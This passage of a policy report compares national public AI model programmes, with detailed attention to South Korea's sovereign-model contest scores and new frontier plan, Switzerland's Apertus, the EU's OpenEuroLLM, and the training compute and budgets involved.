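In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, whose Motif 3 had by far the best score of the competing models on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that it was the highest-scoring model from any country except the United States and China. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry published the same day. Kim (2026) gives them in full in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

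| Test (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean state benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI startups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

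The ministry divided each team's index score by four, so Motif's lead over LG, 47.4 points to 31.0, counted for only about four points out of 100. LG more than made up that difference in the ratings from experts and users. If the ministry had left out both groups of users, LG would have come last and Motif second.

The users tried each model through a website its team had supplied, so their marks reflected the website as well as the model. Motif also argued that people might favour a famous company over an unknown startup. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand and wanted models people would use. Some observers had suspected that models were tuned to the tests, but the ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

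The contest was designed to produce a useful national product, and its scoring suits that purpose. However, the Korean organisation with the most capable general-purpose model in August 2026 was the one that the ministry eliminated.

The surviving teams were also far from the 95 per cent target, with index scores of 31 to 37. In October, shortly before Artificial Analysis revised the index, the leading model scored 58, and 95 per cent of that is about 55. In January Ryu had said that some Korean models, including LG's, had met or exceeded their targets, but each company had set its own targets.

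### A separate frontier programme

By September the ministry was reconsidering the whole plan. The contest will continue, and the ministry expects to choose two of the three remaining teams in February 2027. But Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the contest will focus more on practical and industrial uses, while a separate programme tries to build a frontier model.

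The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, in the new programme. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Companies must match the investment with private money. The ministry intends to invite applications as soon as parliament passes the budget in December and to choose the recipients around February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

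In the contest, each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months. Ryu now says that this is too few to keep up with frontier models, and that companies and experts agreed Korea should concentrate its resources instead of spreading them among competitors. He also lowered the target. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026) quotes him as saying that competing with American companies on equal terms would be an unrealistic aim, but that Korea could come close to the best Chinese models. The new target is only slightly lower, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached almost exactly 95 per cent of the leader's score in October.

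Running both programmes may waste money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports Lee Seong-yeob's view that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeded, leaving little reason to continue the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to say what it hoped to achieve and by when, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

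Naver has moved partly into specialised AI. In September it beat a group led by SK Telecom to a government project to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and the means to reconstruct the training data, so another laboratory with enough chips could repeat the work.

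The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Around 40 per cent of the data was not in English. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, including from older collections of web pages. They also used a training method that skips a small share of tokens when adjusting the weights, which makes the model less likely to memorise long passages word for word.

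By the usual formula, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 60 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but below its threshold for systemic risk. The training ran on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once.

In the developers' tests, the larger Apertus model was about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at general language understanding, but weaker than the best open-weight models of its size at mathematics and programming. Meta had released that Llama model 14 months earlier, after training it on a similar amount of text. The Swiss result suggests that a public research group with similar computing power can match an older commercial model. Apertus was far behind the leading models of 2025 and is much further behind today's.

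This may not matter much to a researcher or a Swiss hospital. The researcher can trace an error back to the training data, and the hospital can run the model on its own computers. Neither is possible with Claude or Gemini, though the hospital could also run a more capable Chinese model.

### OpenEuroLLM and the EU's plans for a frontier model

OpenEuroLLM is a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres that began work in February 2025. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company Silo AI co-leads it. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. This budget excludes computing power, which comes mostly from Europe's public supercomputers.

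The group plans a family of open models that cover all 24 official EU languages and the languages of countries hoping to join the EU. One of the group's aims is independence from foreign companies, but the American chip company AMD has owned Silo AI since 2024.

OpenEuroLLM's early releases were mainly research tools. They included 38 small models, mostly for a single language, that let researchers compare the quality of training data across languages. Each has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. That works out at roughly 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute per model, little more than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. These models were groundwork for a general-purpose model and don't show that OpenEuroLLM has built one.

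EuroLLM, a separate project with a similar name, had made more progress by December 2024, when a group that included universities in Lisbon and Edinburgh released a 9-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Training took around 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just over twice the threshold.

The European Commission has since become more ambitious. In its *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025, it promised a Frontier AI Initiative to bring together Europe's leading developers, and in 2026 it launched a competition to build an open model of at least 400 billion parameters. It also wants to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory would give Europe a place to train a frontier model, but an organisation would still have to train it, and companies might use most of the chips for other work.

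### Japan, India, the Emirates, the United States and China

Many national AI programmes do not train a model themselves. Japan's economy ministry, METI, for example, has supplied computing power to developers since February 2024 through its GENIAC scheme, which chose 16 projects for its fourth round. The table separates this kind of support from training by public institutions and from work that starts with another organisation's model weights.

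| Country | Support for other developers | Pretraining by public institutions | Adaptation of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | GENIAC supplies computing power | The National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, which has trained a 172-billion-parameter model | Some GENIAC companies have built on Qwen |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission gives chosen companies, such as Sarvam AI, access to chips | BharatGen, a group of public universities led by IIT Bombay | Sarvam built one 2025 model on a Mistral model, then trained others from scratch |
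| United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment in AI companies and data centres | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models | A state-funded university built its first K2 Think model on Qwen |
| United States | Public computing power for researchers, and a grant for the non-profit Ai2's open models | No national general-purpose model; government laboratories concentrate on science | Mostly left to companies and universities |
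| China | A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, and subsidised computing | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory built its science model Intern-S1 on Qwen |

The same organisation can appear in more than one column. The Emirati university first built K2 Think on Qwen, then released a version built on its own base model, so the university's classification changed within a few months although the product kept its name.

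A model's funding is also weak evidence of who is building it. Private companies train nearly all of the leading models in the United States and China, which have two of the strongest AI industries in the world. A state can also just buy shares in a developer, as a British government fund did with Ineffable Intelligence.

### AGI as a public goal

National programmes seldom name AGI as their aim. South Korea's official plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), aims to make the country one of the world's top three in AI and lists securing AI models as one of 12 areas of work. Switzerland's Apertus and the EU's OpenEuroLLM emphasise openness and language coverage.

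Some government-backed projects and proposals do aim explicitly at AGI. South Korea's science ministry has a separate AGI project, which it may combine with the frontier programme. In China, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, has the goal in its name. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government's later Genesis Mission instead aims to speed up scientific research with AI.

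South Korea's reasons for its frontier programme resemble those AGI companies give. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants it to address "challenges facing humanity that could not previously be solved" and cybersecurity threats. But he is proposing a very capable general-purpose model and has not promised human-level AI.

### Public and private computing power

The largest known estimate of the compute used to train a company's model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figures below for public programmes come from the usual formula, except the Korean one, which assumes a single six-month training run on 1,000 B200 chips, each running at half its top speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

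| Model or programme | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times more GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|
| One Korean team, six months (upper limit) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | About 50 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 150 |
| Falcon 180B (Emirates, 2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 250 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.2 × 10²³ | About 4,300 |

No Korean team could use all its chips on one run, because it also needs some for experiments and post-training. But some teams also have their own chips, which the estimate leaves out.

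The difference in spending is just as large. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion. The Korean government's investment in its frontier programme would cover about a month of that, and OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget would cover less than a day. The comparison is slightly unfair to Korea, because the chips it buys will last for years, whereas much of Anthropic's bill is for rented computing and for serving customers.

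Ryu's lower target is more realistic. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of what one Korean team's chips could theoretically do in half a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro surely took much more, and Moonshot has years of experience that a new programme would have to acquire. But the Motif model that the ministry eliminated came within eight points of Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score on the same index, and Ryu described Motif as a company with a small research staff.
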